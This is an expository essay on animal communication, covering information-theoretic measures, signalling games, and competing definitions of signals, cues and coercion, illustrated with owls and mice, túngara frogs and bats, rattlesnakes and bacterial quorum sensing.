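# Information leakage, communication and deception in animals and machines

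## Senders, receivers and information

Biologists and philosophers who study animal communication ask how animals affect one another through calls, colours, scents and movements, and when one animal deceives another. For example, a mouse walks across dry leaves, and an owl in the tree above hears the rustle and knows roughly where to strike. Did the mouse communicate anything to the owl? If the mouse learns to cross the leaves silently, does it then deceive the owl?

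The answers depend on definitions, which the field has never agreed on. Stegmann (2013), in *A primer on information and influence in animal communication*, opens with a complaint from the biologist Marian Dawkins that the confusions had reached "monumental proportions", with leading theorists unable to agree even on what to call a signal. Researchers agree more about the tools. Godfrey-Smith (2012), in *Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals*, traces the modern work to the mathematical theory of information that Claude Shannon published in 1948 and a model of signalling that the philosopher David Lewis published in 1969.

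### The two parties and their interests

The sender is the animal whose trait or behaviour carries information, and the receiver is the animal that responds to it. Stegmann gives the example of fireflies. A male flashes as he flies, a female flashes back, and they swap roles with each flash until he finds her. Neither word implies intention. The mouse counts as a sender even though it would do better to send nothing, which is a reason to be a little wary of the word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Information* (2024) repeats a warning against forcing a sender and a receiver onto every interaction that seems to involve information.

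Biologists count what each party gains or loses in fitness, which is roughly the number of surviving offspring an animal can expect to leave. Sender and receiver have common interests if, in every situation, the receiver's possible acts rank in the same order for both of them. Their interests conflict completely if the order for one is always the reverse of the order for the other. Godfrey-Smith points out that there are many cases in between. The parties might agree on the best act but disagree about the worst, or agree only in some situations. Two fireflies of one species looking for a mate have nearly common interests. The interests of the mouse and the owl conflict completely, since the best strike for the owl is the worst one for the mouse.

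The remaining term is function. A theory of biological function should distinguish what a trait is for from what else it does. Noses hold up glasses, for example, but that isn't what they are for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) describes how the philosopher Larry Wright tried to draw this distinction in the 1970s. In his analysis, the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a result of X's being there. In the mouse's case, X is its ordinary way of walking and Z is the noise. The noise results from the walking, so the second condition holds. But mice don't walk as they do because it makes a noise, so the first condition fails and the noise is only a side effect.

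Later "selected-effect" accounts interpret Wright's first condition as a claim about past selection. *Rethinking Biological Functions* uses the example of the heart. Hearts are here today because ancestral hearts pumped blood well, and the pressure waves they also produce played no part in that. Robert Cummins's rival account defines a part's function as whatever it contributes to some capacity of the larger system. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, this definition is broad enough to cover contributions to disease or death. One could therefore use it to say that the rustle has a function in the mouse's getting eaten. That is too broad for questions about communication, because it doesn't distinguish a noise that an animal happens to make from a noise that exists because others hear it.

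The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science counts individual learning and social transmission as selective processes, as well as genetic selection, because both can preserve behaviour that works. So if a mouse has survived a few near misses and now puts its feet down slowly, its gait has the function of keeping owls from hearing it. The rustle, by contrast, informs the owl but has no function that involves owls.

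### Information as a change in probability

To say how much the owl learns from the rustle, one compares the probability of a mouse in the patch before the sound with the probability after it. Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, give the standard formula, which they credit to the philosopher Brian Skyrms:

I(m,q) = log2( P(q|m) / P(q) )

Here q is a state of the world, m is the event that carries information about it, P(q) is the probability of the state without taking the event into account, and P(q|m) is its probability given the event. If the two probabilities are equal, the ratio is 1, the logarithm is 0 and the event carries no information about that state. With base-2 logarithms the unit is the bit, and each bit represents a doubling of the state's probability.

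Suppose the probability that a mouse is in the patch rises from 0.1 to 0.8 when the owl hears a rustle. The ratio is 8, and log2(8) = 3, so the sound carries 3 bits about the presence of a mouse. The probability that the patch is empty falls from 0.9 to 0.2, which gives about −2.17 bits for that state. Godfrey-Smith explains that for Skyrms the content of a signal is the whole list of such changes, here (3, −2.17), and that the total amount of information is their average, weighted by the new probabilities. In this case the total is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × (−2.17), or a little under 2 bits.

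The figure of 0.8 has to come from somewhere. It comes from how often leaves rustle with and without a mouse under them. Stegmann works through the same kind of sum for red deer. A stag starts with even odds that his rival is weak. Strong stags roar frequently 80% of the time and weak ones 5% of the time, so when the rival roars frequently, the probability that he is weak drops from 0.5 to 0.06. For the owl, say that leaves rustle in 72% of the moments when a mouse is in the patch and in 2% of the moments when there is only wind. Then the probability of a mouse given a rustle is

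(0.1 × 0.72) / (0.1 × 0.72 + 0.9 × 0.02) = 0.072 / 0.09 = 0.8.

This calculation doesn't depend on anyone's purposes. The same frequencies would give the same 3 bits if the mouse were calling to the owl deliberately, or if mice had evolved to rustle for the benefit of owls. The mouse also carries 3 bits about the rustle, because a rustle has a probability of 0.09 overall and 0.72 when a mouse is present, which is again a ratio of 8. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this symmetry among the reasons why many philosophers doubt that correlation is all biologists mean by information. A vervet monkey's alarm call is about the snake, but nobody thinks the snake is about the call. The entry adds that correlations are almost everywhere and can't be false.

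A single event can still move the probabilities the wrong way. When wind rustles the leaves over an empty patch, the owl's probability that a mouse is there rises from 0.1 to 0.8. Skyrms calls this misinformation, meaning that the event lowers the probability of the state that actually holds or raises the probability of one that doesn't. The wind has misinformed the owl in this sense, although nobody has deceived it.

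A further complication is whether information exists when nobody uses it. Stegmann recalls a bitter dispute in the 1970s over whether honeybees find flowers by following the dances of returning foragers or by smell. Both camps accepted that the dance carried information about where the flowers were, because it correlated with their location whether or not other bees used it. But if information is what a receiver can infer, an animal that doesn't know the relevant correlation, such as an owl that has never learned what rustling goes with, gets no information.

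The other is Godfrey-Smith's objection that a receiver needs to know how the world probably is, not how far the probability has moved. This seems right for the owl. A rise in probability from 0.01 to 0.08 is also 3 bits, but it would usually be a poor reason to leave the branch. The formula is a good measure of how much an event changes a probability, but it doesn't determine what the event means or what the receiver should do about it.

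### Lewis's signalling game

The formula also leaves out payoffs, or what the sender and receiver stand to gain. Martínez, in *Deception as Cooperation*, finds it surprising that payoffs play no role in the usual informational analysis, since the interests of the two parties plausibly affect what passes between them. Payoffs belong to the other half of the theory, the signalling game.

In the game, chance picks a state of the world. The sender sees the state and sends a signal. The receiver sees the signal but not the state, and chooses an act. Each then gets a payoff that depends on the state and the act. The signals have no meaning to begin with.

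Vervet monkeys, for example, take cover in bushes when they hear the call for an eagle, and stand upright and scan the ground when they hear the call for a snake. Suppose eagles and snakes are equally likely, only two calls, A and B, are available, and the sender and receiver both do well if the receiver is safe. Each cell of the table lists the sender's payoff first.

| State | Hide in bushes | Stand and scan the ground |
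| --- | --- | --- |
| Eagle | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Snake | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

A sender that responds to the state has two possible rules: call A for eagles and B for snakes, or the reverse. A receiver that responds to the call also has two: hide on A and scan on B, or the reverse. If the rules match, both monkeys get a payoff of 1 every time, and Lewis called such a pair of rules a signalling system. The two signalling systems are equally good, and nothing about the sounds favours either, which is why he thought of meaning as a convention.

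If the rules don't match, both monkeys get 0 every time, even though the calls carry as much information as before. Call A still changes the probability of an eagle from 0.5 to 1, or to 0 under the reversed rule, but the listener stands in the open looking at the ground when an eagle comes down. Skyrms (2008), in *Signals*, uses this kind of case to show that successful transmission depends on more than the amount of information. The receiver also has to act as it would if it could see the state for itself.

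Lewis's players were rational agents with thoughts about each other. Skyrms replaced them with populations that evolve. In his model a strategy spreads when it earns more than the population does on average, and dwindles when it earns less. Write s for the share of animals that follow the strategy, v for what they earn on average, and w for the average over everyone. Then

ds/dt = s(v − w). Let y be the share of senders with the reversed rule and x the share of receivers with the reversed rule. A reversed sender earns x on average and an ordinary one earns 1 − x, and the equation becomes dy/dt = y(1 − y)(2x − 1). Reversed senders therefore increase whenever more than half of the receivers are reversed, and decrease when fewer than half are. The same goes for receivers, with x and y exchanged. The two populations pull each other towards one convention or the other, and almost every starting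 mixture ends up at a signalling system.

Learners can also arrive at a signalling system by trial and error. Skyrms describes learners who become more likely to repeat whatever succeeded last time in the same circumstances, and cites a proof that in this simplest game they reach a signalling system with probability one. They are less certain to reach one when some states are more likely than others. If nine predators in ten are eagles, a listener who always hides is right 90% of the time without any help from the caller, and a population can get stuck doing this.

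The same analysis applies to the mouse and the owl. The mouse is in the left or right patch, and the owl strikes left or right. A hit is worth 1 to the owl and 0 to the mouse, and a miss is worth 0 to the owl and 1 to the mouse. If mice squeaked on the left and clicked on the right, owls would learn the code, and then a mouse that swapped the two sounds would live longer. Swapping would spread until owls adjusted to it, and so on. According to Godfrey-Smith, when interests are completely opposed, the only equilibrium is one where the sender sends nothing informative and the receiver pays no attention.

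Owls listen for the rustle of mice moving through leaves. The mouse doesn't choose the rustle from a set of possible sounds. It has to find food, and crossing the leaves makes a noise unless the mouse goes slowly, which takes longer. The rustle persists as a by-product of something useful, which is some reason to deny that the mouse communicated anything, however many bits the owl received. Most biologists would say that the rustle is not a signal, because mice didn't evolve it for its effect on owls.

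### Giving away, holding back and supplying false information

The rustling mouse gives away information: the owl's probability that a mouse is in the patch rises from 0.1 to 0.8, and the mouse is there. A mouse that moves silently withholds information. In the simplest case, the owl's probability stays at 0.1, so the ratio is 1 and the owl receives 0 bits and no false information. A mouse could give false information by flicking a pebble into the next patch, which is empty. If a mouse was as likely to be in that patch as in any other, and the pebble sounds like a footfall, the owl's probability for that patch also rises from 0.1 to 0.8. The owl again receives 3 bits, but the information is false because no mouse is there.

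In real animals, a limp can leak information or deceive. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, an injured deer's limp reveals to a wolf that the deer will be easy prey. Piping plovers limp without being injured, and Artiga and Paternotte count this as deception.

People disagree about whether withholding information is deception. In *Going deep*, Kopp describes a model with four methods of deception, one of which is hiding a fact in background noise, as camouflage does. Godfrey-Smith holds that saying something weaker than what you know is not deception. He was writing about vague signals, not silence, but his view extends naturally to a mouse that keeps quiet.

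Silence is harder to classify than it looks, though. If most mice rustle 72% of the time, an owl that hears nothing from a patch should lower its probability of a mouse there from 0.1 to about 0.03. When a silent mouse is there, this moves the owl further from the truth, so the silence is misinformation in Skyrms's sense, even though the mouse has supplied nothing. The effect depends on the other mice. If they all learn to walk silently, so that leaves rustle no more often with a mouse than without one, silence is no longer evidence and the owl's probability stays at 0.1.

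## The difference between a signal and a cue

An owl can catch a mouse by hearing it rustle in the leaves, but the mouse doesn't make the noise for the owl's benefit. Whether this counts as communication depends on the definition. An influential definition from 1975 still counted it, whereas most later ones don't. The later definitions are more convincing, although they give odd results in some other cases.

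### Four definitions

The biologist Edward O. Wilson gave the widest definition, which Stegmann reprints, in 1975. He defined communication as an action by one organism or cell that changes the probabilities of another's behaviour in a way that is adaptive for "either one or both the participants". The rustle counts even though the mouse loses by it, because walking is an action that makes the owl more likely to strike at a particular spot, and striking there is adaptive for the owl.

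Other biologists of the time defined signals by information. In 1974, Daniel Otte defined them as traits that natural selection produced or maintained because they convey information to other organisms. Richard Dawkins and John Krebs attacked this idea in 1978. Scarantino (2013), in *Animal communication as information-mediated influence*, explains their reasoning with the example of an unhealthy male bird looking for a mate. If selection favours his call, it does so because the call gets females to mate with him, not because it reveals that he is unhealthy.

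Dawkins and Krebs therefore defined communication as an action that appears to result from selection to influence another animal's sense organs, so that the other animal's behaviour changes to the sender's advantage. The mouse's rustle doesn't qualify, because selection didn't favour the noise and the mouse gains nothing from it. The sender only has to benefit on average, so a bird whose alarm call leads a hawk to it has still given a signal if birds generally do better by calling.

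They also wanted to distinguish signals from force. A male cricket could roll a female along the ground into his burrow. If he sings instead, she walks there herself, so he is using her muscles rather than his own to move her.

John Maynard Smith and David Harper put more emphasis on why a signal evolved. In 1995 they defined a signal as an action or structure that increases an animal's fitness by altering the behaviour of others that detect it, and whose characteristics evolved because they have that effect. Suppose a hare outruns a fox and the fox gives up. The hare has changed the fox's behaviour and benefited, but running fast is not a signal to the fox, because selection would have favoured fast hares even if foxes never gave up. A stag's large body isn't a signal either, though smaller rivals back away from it.

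This definition still included shoves and bites, which also evolved to change what another animal does. In their 2003 book *Animal Signals*, Maynard Smith and Harper therefore added a condition about the receiver. They define a signal as an act or structure that alters the behaviour of other organisms, evolved because of that effect, and works because the receiver's response has also evolved.

Maynard Smith and Harper required that the response to a signal has evolved. They counted a stag's roar as a signal because his rival's retreat depends on evolved properties of the rival's brain and sense organs, but almost everything an animal does depends on those. *The Social Evolution of Pragmatic Behaviour* (Scott-Phillips, 2008) tightened this condition by requiring that the response evolved to be affected by that particular act or structure. On this definition, communication is the successful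 completion of a signalling act, which takes both a signal and a response, each an adaptation to the other.

### Signals, cues, coercion and neither

Scott-Phillips's definition rests on two yes-or-no questions, one about the act and one about the response. Together they give four possibilities.

| | Selection shaped the response to be affected by such acts | Selection did not shape the response for this |
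| --- | --- | --- |
| **Selection shaped the act for its effect on the other animal** | Signal: a vervet monkey gives its eagle call and the others run for the bushes | Coercion: one stag shoves another backwards |
| **Selection did not shape the act for this** | Cue: a mouse rustles and an owl strikes | Neither: a buffalo brushes past a bush and knocks a beetle to the ground |

*The Transition from Animal to Linguistic Communication* (Smit, 2016) includes three of these combinations and omits the unnamed one in the bottom right-hand corner. Smit's example of a cue is a predator's height, which frightens other animals although it didn't evolve to frighten them. So a cue need not be something an animal does. The carbon dioxide that a mammal breathes out is also a cue for mosquitoes.

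Microbiologists have borrowed the same three-way distinction. The review *Evolutionary theory of bacterial quorum sensing* applies it to molecules that bacteria release and other bacteria detect.

### Why using a cue is not communicating

The table already places the rustle outside communication, but a table can't settle a disagreement about definitions. The argument behind it is short:

1. Communication is a joint adaptation. The act exists because of its effect on receivers, and the response exists because of acts of that kind.
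2. A cue involves an adaptation on the receiver's side only.
3. Therefore an animal that uses a cue is not communicating with the animal that produced it.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of them.

Communication can be treated as a joint adaptation because signals depend on receivers in a way that cues don't. If every owl went deaf, mice would still rustle, and might rustle more. If vervets stopped listening to each other, a monkey that called would gain nothing and might attract the eagle, so selection would gradually remove the calls. Receivers' responses also depend on the signals. Scarantino repeats an argument from the biologists William Searcy and Stephen Nowicki that receivers would stop responding to signals that carried no useful information, and senders would then have no reason to send them. Scott-Phillips, Blythe and colleagues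 (2012), in *How do communication systems emerge?*, call the signal and the response "functionally interdependent".

The premise also implies that communication should begin as a cue or as coercion, because two behaviours that are useless without each other are unlikely to appear at the same moment. In *The evolution of communication*, Scott-Phillips compares this prediction with a range of cases. Wilson's definition gives no reason to expect such a beginning, because it counts the cue as communication from the start. This is odd, since Wilson wrote that communication is neither the signal nor the response but the relationship between them. As Scott-Phillips points out, he then required adaptive value on only one side of that relationship.

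Someone who prefers Wilson's definition can reply that it fits what receivers do. An owl that hears a rustle and a vervet that hears a call do much the same thing. Each detects a sound, gets a better idea of what is out there, and acts on it. A physiologist who studied hearing might have no use for a distinction that depends on the sound's evolutionary history.

A contribution to the *'Speaking Our Minds' Book Club*, an online discussion of a later book by Scott-Phillips, strengthens this reply by objecting to the table's symmetry. Reacting to one's surroundings is adaptive even when nobody is signalling, but signalling is adaptive only if somebody can react. Receiving therefore comes first, and a cue is the ordinary situation of an animal perceiving something.

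This seems right, but it doesn't help Wilson much. If using a cue is ordinary perception, then on his definition an animal communicates whenever another one perceives what it is doing and benefits, so a mammal communicates with a mosquito by breathing. The definition also counts force as communication, since a stag that shoves his rival changes the rival's behaviour in a way that is adaptive for the stag. It covers roughly every case in which one organism affects another and at least one of them gains, which is a real category but a much larger one than communication. What the owl does is already called using information.

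Some researchers still find the wide sense convenient. *Look Who's Talking*, a review of work on communication between viruses, accepts a benefit to one or both parties as enough for communication. It writes 'signal' in quotation marks for the narrow sense and without them for the wide one. This is harmless as long as readers know which sense applies. It becomes a problem when someone shows that an animal communicates in the wide sense and then draws conclusions about what its behaviour is for.

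Guppies pose a more serious difficulty for the joint-adaptation premise. Female guppies prefer males with large, bright orange spots. According to *Putting information back into biological communication* (Carazo and Font, 2010), this preference seems to have evolved for finding nutritious orange fruit, and males later took advantage of it. Orange pigment comes from a male's food, and its brightness depends on his parasites, so the spots were probably a fair guide to his quality from the beginning, and females had no need to change their response.

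Under Scott-Phillips's definition, the orange spots are therefore not a signal. The spots evolved because of their effect on females, but the females' response did not evolve as a response to spots. In the table this combination is coercion, which is a strange way to describe a female choosing a healthy mate.

The best way to repair the premise is probably to count what maintains a response as well as what first produced it, as Carazo and Font do when they write "evolved (or is maintained)". If females that respond to orange now have healthier offspring, selection can preserve the response in mate choice, whatever its origin.

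The claim that a cue involves adaptation on only one side also needs some care, because a single act can be both a signal and a cue. Stegmann gives the example of the Pacific rattlesnake, whose rattling is a signal because it probably evolved to warn other animals off. But warm snakes rattle at a higher click rate than cold ones, and large snakes rattle at a different pitch from small ones. Warm snakes are more agile and so more dangerous, and in playback experiments California ground squirrels flagged their tails more at recordings of warm snakes than of cold ones. Nothing suggests that the click rate evolved to tell squirrels the snake's temperature. The claim therefore holds for features of an act, and each feature has to be considered separately.

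Receivers can also shape a cue without turning it into a signal. Suppose owls have caught so many noisy mice that mice have evolved to walk more quietly. Selection by owls has then reduced the noise, but the noise that remains is still a cue. It persists despite its effect on owls, and the definitions from 1995 onwards all require a signal to persist because of its effect on receivers.

In practice it can be hard to tell whether a trait is a signal or a cue. Scarantino concedes that biologists rarely provide compelling evidence of the history of selection that their definitions assume. Cues can also evolve into signals over many generations, and a trait partway through that process won't clearly be either.

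The mouse and the owl still don't count as communicating. If a receiver benefits from a sound by accident, that explains why it listens but not why the sound is made. A definition of communication should cover both.

### Information or influence

Wilson's definition and the three that followed it do not mention information. For Wilson and for Maynard Smith and Harper, the omission was only a choice of wording. Maynard Smith and Harper wrote elsewhere in their book that a signal must carry information of interest to the receiver. Other biologists want to drop the concept of information.

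In *Redefining animal signaling* (2010), Owren, Rendall and Ryan trace how researchers came to describe signals as messages about the sender's arousal, its emotions or what it would do next. On that view a call stands for something, whereas earlier ethologists had seen it as a stimulus that triggers a reaction. Scarantino reports that the definition Owren, Rendall and Ryan propose requires only that signals be adaptations for changing another animal's behaviour. In 2009 the three biologists had objected that the concept of information presupposes that sender and receiver cooperate, that hardly anyone defines it, and that using it means treating animal calls as if they were sentences.

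Their examples include primate screams, which start abruptly and vary wildly in pitch and loudness, making them very good at arousing whoever hears them. Dominant monkeys often give threat calls while they bite or chase a subordinate, and after a while the call alone frightens the subordinate. In some *Engystomops* frogs, the male adds a "chuck" to his whining call, and females find the call more attractive with it because of a bias in their hearing that evolved before the chuck. They think it doesn't help in any of these cases to say that the receiver has decoded a message.

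Vervets that hear an eagle call usually do nothing visible if they are already in the bushes. This is some evidence against the idea that screams work directly on the nervous system, because the same call should then produce much the same reaction everywhere.

Klaus Zuberbühler and his colleagues tested this more directly with wild Diana monkeys in 1999. They played one kind of sound to groups of females for five minutes, by which time the females had stopped responding, and then played an eagle's shriek. Females that had heard the males' leopard alarm calls responded strongly to the shriek. Females that had heard the males' eagle alarm calls hardly responded, even though those calls don't sound like an eagle. The most likely explanation is that the females associated both the eagle alarm calls and the shriek with an eagle, so the shriek gave them no new information.

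The experiment is good evidence that these monkeys get information from these calls, but it can't show that all signals work this way. When researchers played a rival's song to male dark-eyed juncos and put a caged male in their territory for ten minutes, the owners' testosterone rose. Some critics say that an effect on hormones is hardly a transfer of information.

Carazo and Font avoid this part of the dispute by defining information without reference to what happens inside the receiver. They define "functional information" as any attribute of the sender or the environment that correlates with the design of a signal and is responsible for the evolution or maintenance of the response. For example, a female frog that approaches a calling male may find out his location, species and size. If responding to calls is adaptive because of those facts, they are the functional information, even if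 her approach is a reflex.

One account describes communication as a trade. Males call to attract females, not to reveal their size, but females would stop coming if they learned nothing from the calls. Signals with different content can have the same effect. A rival may retreat from a display that correlates with size or from one that correlates with ownership of the territory, and a biologist who recorded only the retreat would miss the difference.

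Carazo and Font define a signal as something that affects other organisms, evolved or persists because of those effects, and works because it transfers functional information to receivers. The third condition is new. A mouse's rustle meets this condition, since owls respond to rustling because it correlates with mice. The only reason the rustle isn't a signal is that mice don't make it for its effect on owls. The new condition therefore doesn't help exclude cues. It replaces the condition on the receiver's response, which was there to exclude coercion.

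Scarantino argues that Maynard Smith and Harper's requirement that the response must have evolved does not exclude shoving. When a strong stag keeps shoving a weaker one, the weaker one eventually gives up and avoids him afterwards. Selection has surely favoured giving way to an animal that has just proved stronger. So the shove alters behaviour, evolved because it does so, and works because the response evolved, which makes it a signal by their definition.

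Grooming raises the same problem. Monkeys groom others partly to be groomed in return, and returning the grooming is an evolved response. Scott-Phillips answers that animals return grooming to obtain more of it later, and that the response therefore didn't evolve to be affected by the earlier grooming. Scarantino replies that the definition requires only that the response evolved as a response to grooming, whatever further benefit made it worthwhile.

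His third counterexample is the anglerfish, which dangles a worm-like lure in front of its mouth. Small fish approach the lure because their ancestors benefited from eating worms, and no part of their response evolved for lures. Under Scott-Phillips's strict condition, the lure isn't a signal, although it seems to be one of the clearest examples.

Scarantino combines the two approaches. Dawkins and Krebs were right that selection favours influence that benefits the sender, but signals exert that influence by carrying information, in roughly Skyrms's sense of a change in probability. A signal is then an act or structure specialised for influencing receivers by carrying information to them. A lure works by raising the probability that a worm is present, since most worm-like objects are worms. A shove and a session of grooming work by physical contact, so they aren't signals on this definition.

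The shove is the weak point in Scarantino's argument. He accepts that the loser of a shoving match also learns that his opponent is stronger, but he treats this as a by-product. Yet he says that the loser's later deference probably helps explain why shoving evolved. If so, it is hard to see why the information that produces the deference should be only a by-product.

Any version of the combined definition must define information independently of influence. Billings and Blumstein (2019) report that biologists formally assume information has passed whenever a signaller influences a receiver's behaviour. Under that assumption, the two camps could never disagree about a case. They can disagree if information is defined independently, and the main definitions divide as follows.

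| Case | Adaptive for either party (1975) | Shaped to benefit the sender (1978) | Act and response each adapted to the other (2008) | Specialised to influence by informing (2013) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An owl strikes at a rustling mouse | Yes | No | No | No |
| A stag gives way after a shove | Yes | No | No, though the response may well have evolved | No, if the information is a by-product |
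| A female guppy chooses an orange male | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| A small fish swims up to an anglerfish's lure | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The dispute over information thus matters for signals, such as the guppy's spots and the anglerfish's lure, that exploit a response which evolved for something else, but it makes no difference to cues.

### From natural selection to learning and culture

So far "shaped" has meant shaped by natural selection, which is enough for many animals. *What is Animal Communication?* (Palazzolo, 2026) gives the example of Japanese and rhesus macaques. Each species can make both coos and gruff calls, but at play Japanese macaques coo and rhesus macaques make the gruff call, even when they grow up among the other species. People don't inherit words like "rain", however, so a definition that requires an evolved signal would exclude language from communication.

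Scott-Phillips saw the problem in 2008 and set out to generalise his definition to human utterances. In his earlier definition, an action and a reaction had both "evolved" for their roles. His later book, as quoted in the *'Speaking Our Minds' Book Club*, replaces "evolved" with "designed". He also notes that people who model communication on computers had already reached an equivalent definition in terms of causes.

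Palazzolo finds the same approach in two philosophers, Ruth Millikan and Mitchell Green, who count natural selection, learning and deliberate intention as kinds of design. Millikan explains the function of words, like that of the heart, by their past effects. English speakers keep saying "It is raining" when it rains because hearers have learned about the rain that way, and both speakers and hearers have generally benefited. Green's account is easier to apply to threats between rivals because, unlike Millikan's, it doesn't require the two parties to be designed to cooperate.

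If we use "design" in this wider sense, the table applies to learned behaviour unchanged. When a cat has learned to come running at the sound of its owner opening a tin, the sound is a cue, because the owner isn't making it to call the cat. If the owner notices this and starts tapping tins to call the cat in from the garden, the tapping is a signal. The cat may also learn to meow at an empty bowl because meowing has brought food, and the owner may learn to fill the bowl because meowing has meant a hungry cat. The meow is then a signal from the cat to the owner, which developed over a few weeks instead of thousands of generations.

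The extension does not cover all communication. Someone who improvises a gesture to a stranger across a noisy room is communicating, but neither selection nor learning has shaped the gesture. Millikan and Green can include it only because they count intention as a kind of design. The philosopher Paul Grice based his account of communication on such intentions.

A history of learning is often easier to investigate than a history of selection. If a cat's meow is a learned signal, the cat should eventually stop meowing when its owner stops responding. The sound of a tin being opened is only a cue, so the owner will keep opening tins for dinner even if the cat no longer comes. Both predictions can be tested at home, whereas we can't deafen every owl and wait to see whether mice change how they walk.

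## Eavesdroppers, bacteria and other hard cases

Mice don't rustle to inform other animals, so the rustle is easy to classify. Classification is harder when selection shaped a sound for one listener but a different animal uses it, or when nobody knows why an organism releases a chemical. Frogs, rattlesnakes, bacteria and plants provide examples.

### Frogs, females and bats

Male túngara frogs call for females from puddles on the floor of Panama's forests. The call always starts with a whine, which lasts about 400 milliseconds and falls from roughly 900 to 400 hertz, according to *Environmental conditions limit attractiveness of a complex sexual signal*. A male can add one or more "chucks", each 10 to 20 milliseconds long and higher in pitch, and usually does so when he hears a rival or when a fertile female is present. *Cadences of the collective* reports that females find calls with chucks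 five times as attractive as whines alone.

Fringe-lipped bats eat these frogs and find them by the same calls. In the laboratory the bats land on loudspeakers playing frog calls, so the sound alone is enough to attract them. They also prefer calls with chucks. *Variation in sexual signals and defensive strategies elicits receiver-dependent shifts in attractiveness* cites an experiment with pairs of calling males in which the proportion of chucks explained 84% of the variation in females' preferences and 74% of the variation in bats' preferences. Its own experiment found no direct effect of chucks on either animal's preferences. The results probably differ because earlier experiments kept out the midges that bite calling frogs and change how the other animals behave, so the two percentages apply to a simplified setting without midges.

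By Wilson's definition, the frog communicates with the bat, because the call changes what the bat does and the bat gains a meal. But by the later definitions, he communicates only with other frogs, because their responses shaped the call. For the bat, the call is a cue, and the bat is eavesdropping. Males call to attract females, despite the bats. UT Austin's *Bats Use Water Ripples to Hunt Frogs* explains that a male stops calling immediately when he detects a bat's shadow overhead.

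Eavesdropping is common. *Host Call Frequency Drives Attractiveness to an Eavesdropping Micropredator* lists bats, lizards, birds and many flies that track their victims by sound. Eavesdropping can also lead animals to lose a signal. On the Hawaiian island of Kauai, a parasitic fly finds male field crickets by their song and deposits larvae that kill them. A mutation that leaves males unable to sing has since spread among the crickets there. The fly has changed the crickets' behaviour a great deal, but only by killing the ones it hears, as owls might make mice quieter.

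The chuck is harder to classify than the whine. It exploits an older bias in females' hearing, so it is coercion under Scott-Phillips's strict definition, like the orange spots of guppies. If the definition also counts whatever maintains a response, the classification depends on whether females that prefer chucks now do better than females that don't. A choice test can't show this because it measures only which calls females prefer.

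Calling also makes ripples on the water. Halfwerk and colleagues (2014), in *Risky ripples allow bats and frogs to eavesdrop*, found that male frogs doubled their vocal responses to a rival's recorded call when ripples were added. Bats preferred to attack model frogs with ripples around them, probably because they could detect the ripples by echolocation. The ripples keep spreading after a frog stops calling, so falling silent protects him less. Leaf litter on the water seems to remove the bats' advantage, perhaps because it stops the ripples.

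As far as anyone has shown, the ripples are a by-product of calling, which makes them a cue for both rivals and bats. If males benefited from deterring rivals with ripples, selection could favour making bigger ones. A male that disturbed the water more than his call required would be some evidence of such selection.

Swatting defends a frog against the midges that eavesdrop on his calls, but it also makes its own ripples, a cue that leads rival males to signal more. *Ripple effects in a communication network* gives the typical figures used to make recordings for bats and female frogs to choose between. A male that swats every two seconds makes 0.34 calls a second with one chuck in each. A rival exposed to strong ripples from swats at that rate makes 0.5 calls a second with 1.75 chucks in each, or more than two and a half times as many chucks a second.

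### What a rattle gives away

Two different receivers use the frog's call, whereas a single receiver can get both a warning and leaked information from the Pacific rattlesnake's rattle. Its click rate and pitch can reveal the snake's temperature and size.

California ground squirrels have reason to want this information. Adults have some resistance to rattlesnake venom and harass the snakes, partly to defend their young, and the harassment makes the snakes rattle. Swaisgood, Rowe and Owings (1999) compare the encounter to a fight between members of the same species, in which each assesses the other before going further. They played free-living squirrels recorded rattles from small and large snakes, each either cold or warm, and used soft and loud tones as controls.

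The squirrels reacted more to warm snakes than to cold ones, and they flagged their tails more at rattles than at tones. How often they stood on their hind legs and how long they hesitated before returning to the loudspeaker also varied with the acoustic cues to the snake's size and temperature. Many of these differences lasted up to ten minutes after the sound stopped.

Stegmann notes, however, that warm snakes rattle more loudly as well as faster. Loudness can't be the whole explanation, since even loud tones provoked less tail-flagging than rattles did. But the comparison between warm and cold snakes doesn't separate the effect of loudness from that of click rate. Either way, the squirrels were responding to a feature that varies with the snake's temperature.

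This is good evidence that squirrels use a cue. The evidence that the rattle is a warning is less direct, although textbooks treat this as obvious. For a long time, controlled studies had tested reactions to rattling only in these squirrels, which are a poor test of whether it deters. Adult squirrels are neither predators nor prey of the snakes, and a squirrel will approach a loudspeaker playing a rattle and eat in front of it, though cautiously. Burrowing owls provide some support. They defend themselves against mammals with a hiss that closely resembles a rattle, and the hiss would be of little use if mammals ignored rattles.

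The click rate may not be purely a by-product either. National Geographic describes research finding that people hear separate rattles at low rates, but at high rates the sounds fuse and seem louder, even though their amplitude is about the same. The herpetologist Bree Putman, who was not involved in the research, suggested that rattling might also serve to confuse predators. If so, selection may have shaped fast rattling for its effect on listeners.

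That wouldn't turn the temperature information into a signal. A snake might rattle faster because speed is frightening, but if a cold snake can't rattle as fast as a warm one, its top rate still reveals its temperature. The rate would then be a signal of danger and a cue to temperature. Whether selection did shape the rate is an open question, and how people hear the rattle is only indirect evidence of how the animals that rattlesnakes evolved with hear it.

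### Why bacteria release molecules

Many bacteria release small molecules and switch certain genes on or off once the concentration passes a threshold. The concentration tends to rise with the number of cells, so each cell is in effect responding to crowding. Microbiologists call this quorum sensing. It is useful, for example, when bacteria secrete enzymes to break down food outside the cell. A lone cell loses most of the enzyme and food as they drift away, but a crowd can recover them.

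In quorum sensing, a cell's response to a molecule shows only that the molecule affects the cell, though microbiologists often describe the process as communication between cells. The molecule could be a signal, waste that other cells use as a cue, or a means by which one species manipulates another.

The energy needed to make the molecule helps somewhat in choosing between these. Cells power chemical work with a molecule called ATP. *Staphylococcus aureus* makes its quorum-sensing peptide from a chain of 46 amino acids, which takes 184 ATP to build at 4 ATP per amino acid. The simplest of the homoserine lactones, which many other bacteria use, takes about 8. A third molecule, autoinducer-2 (AI-2), takes at most 1. Cells produce it while breaking down a compound that would otherwise block important enzymes, so it resembles the mouse's rustle in that cells might well release it even if no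 other cell could detect it.

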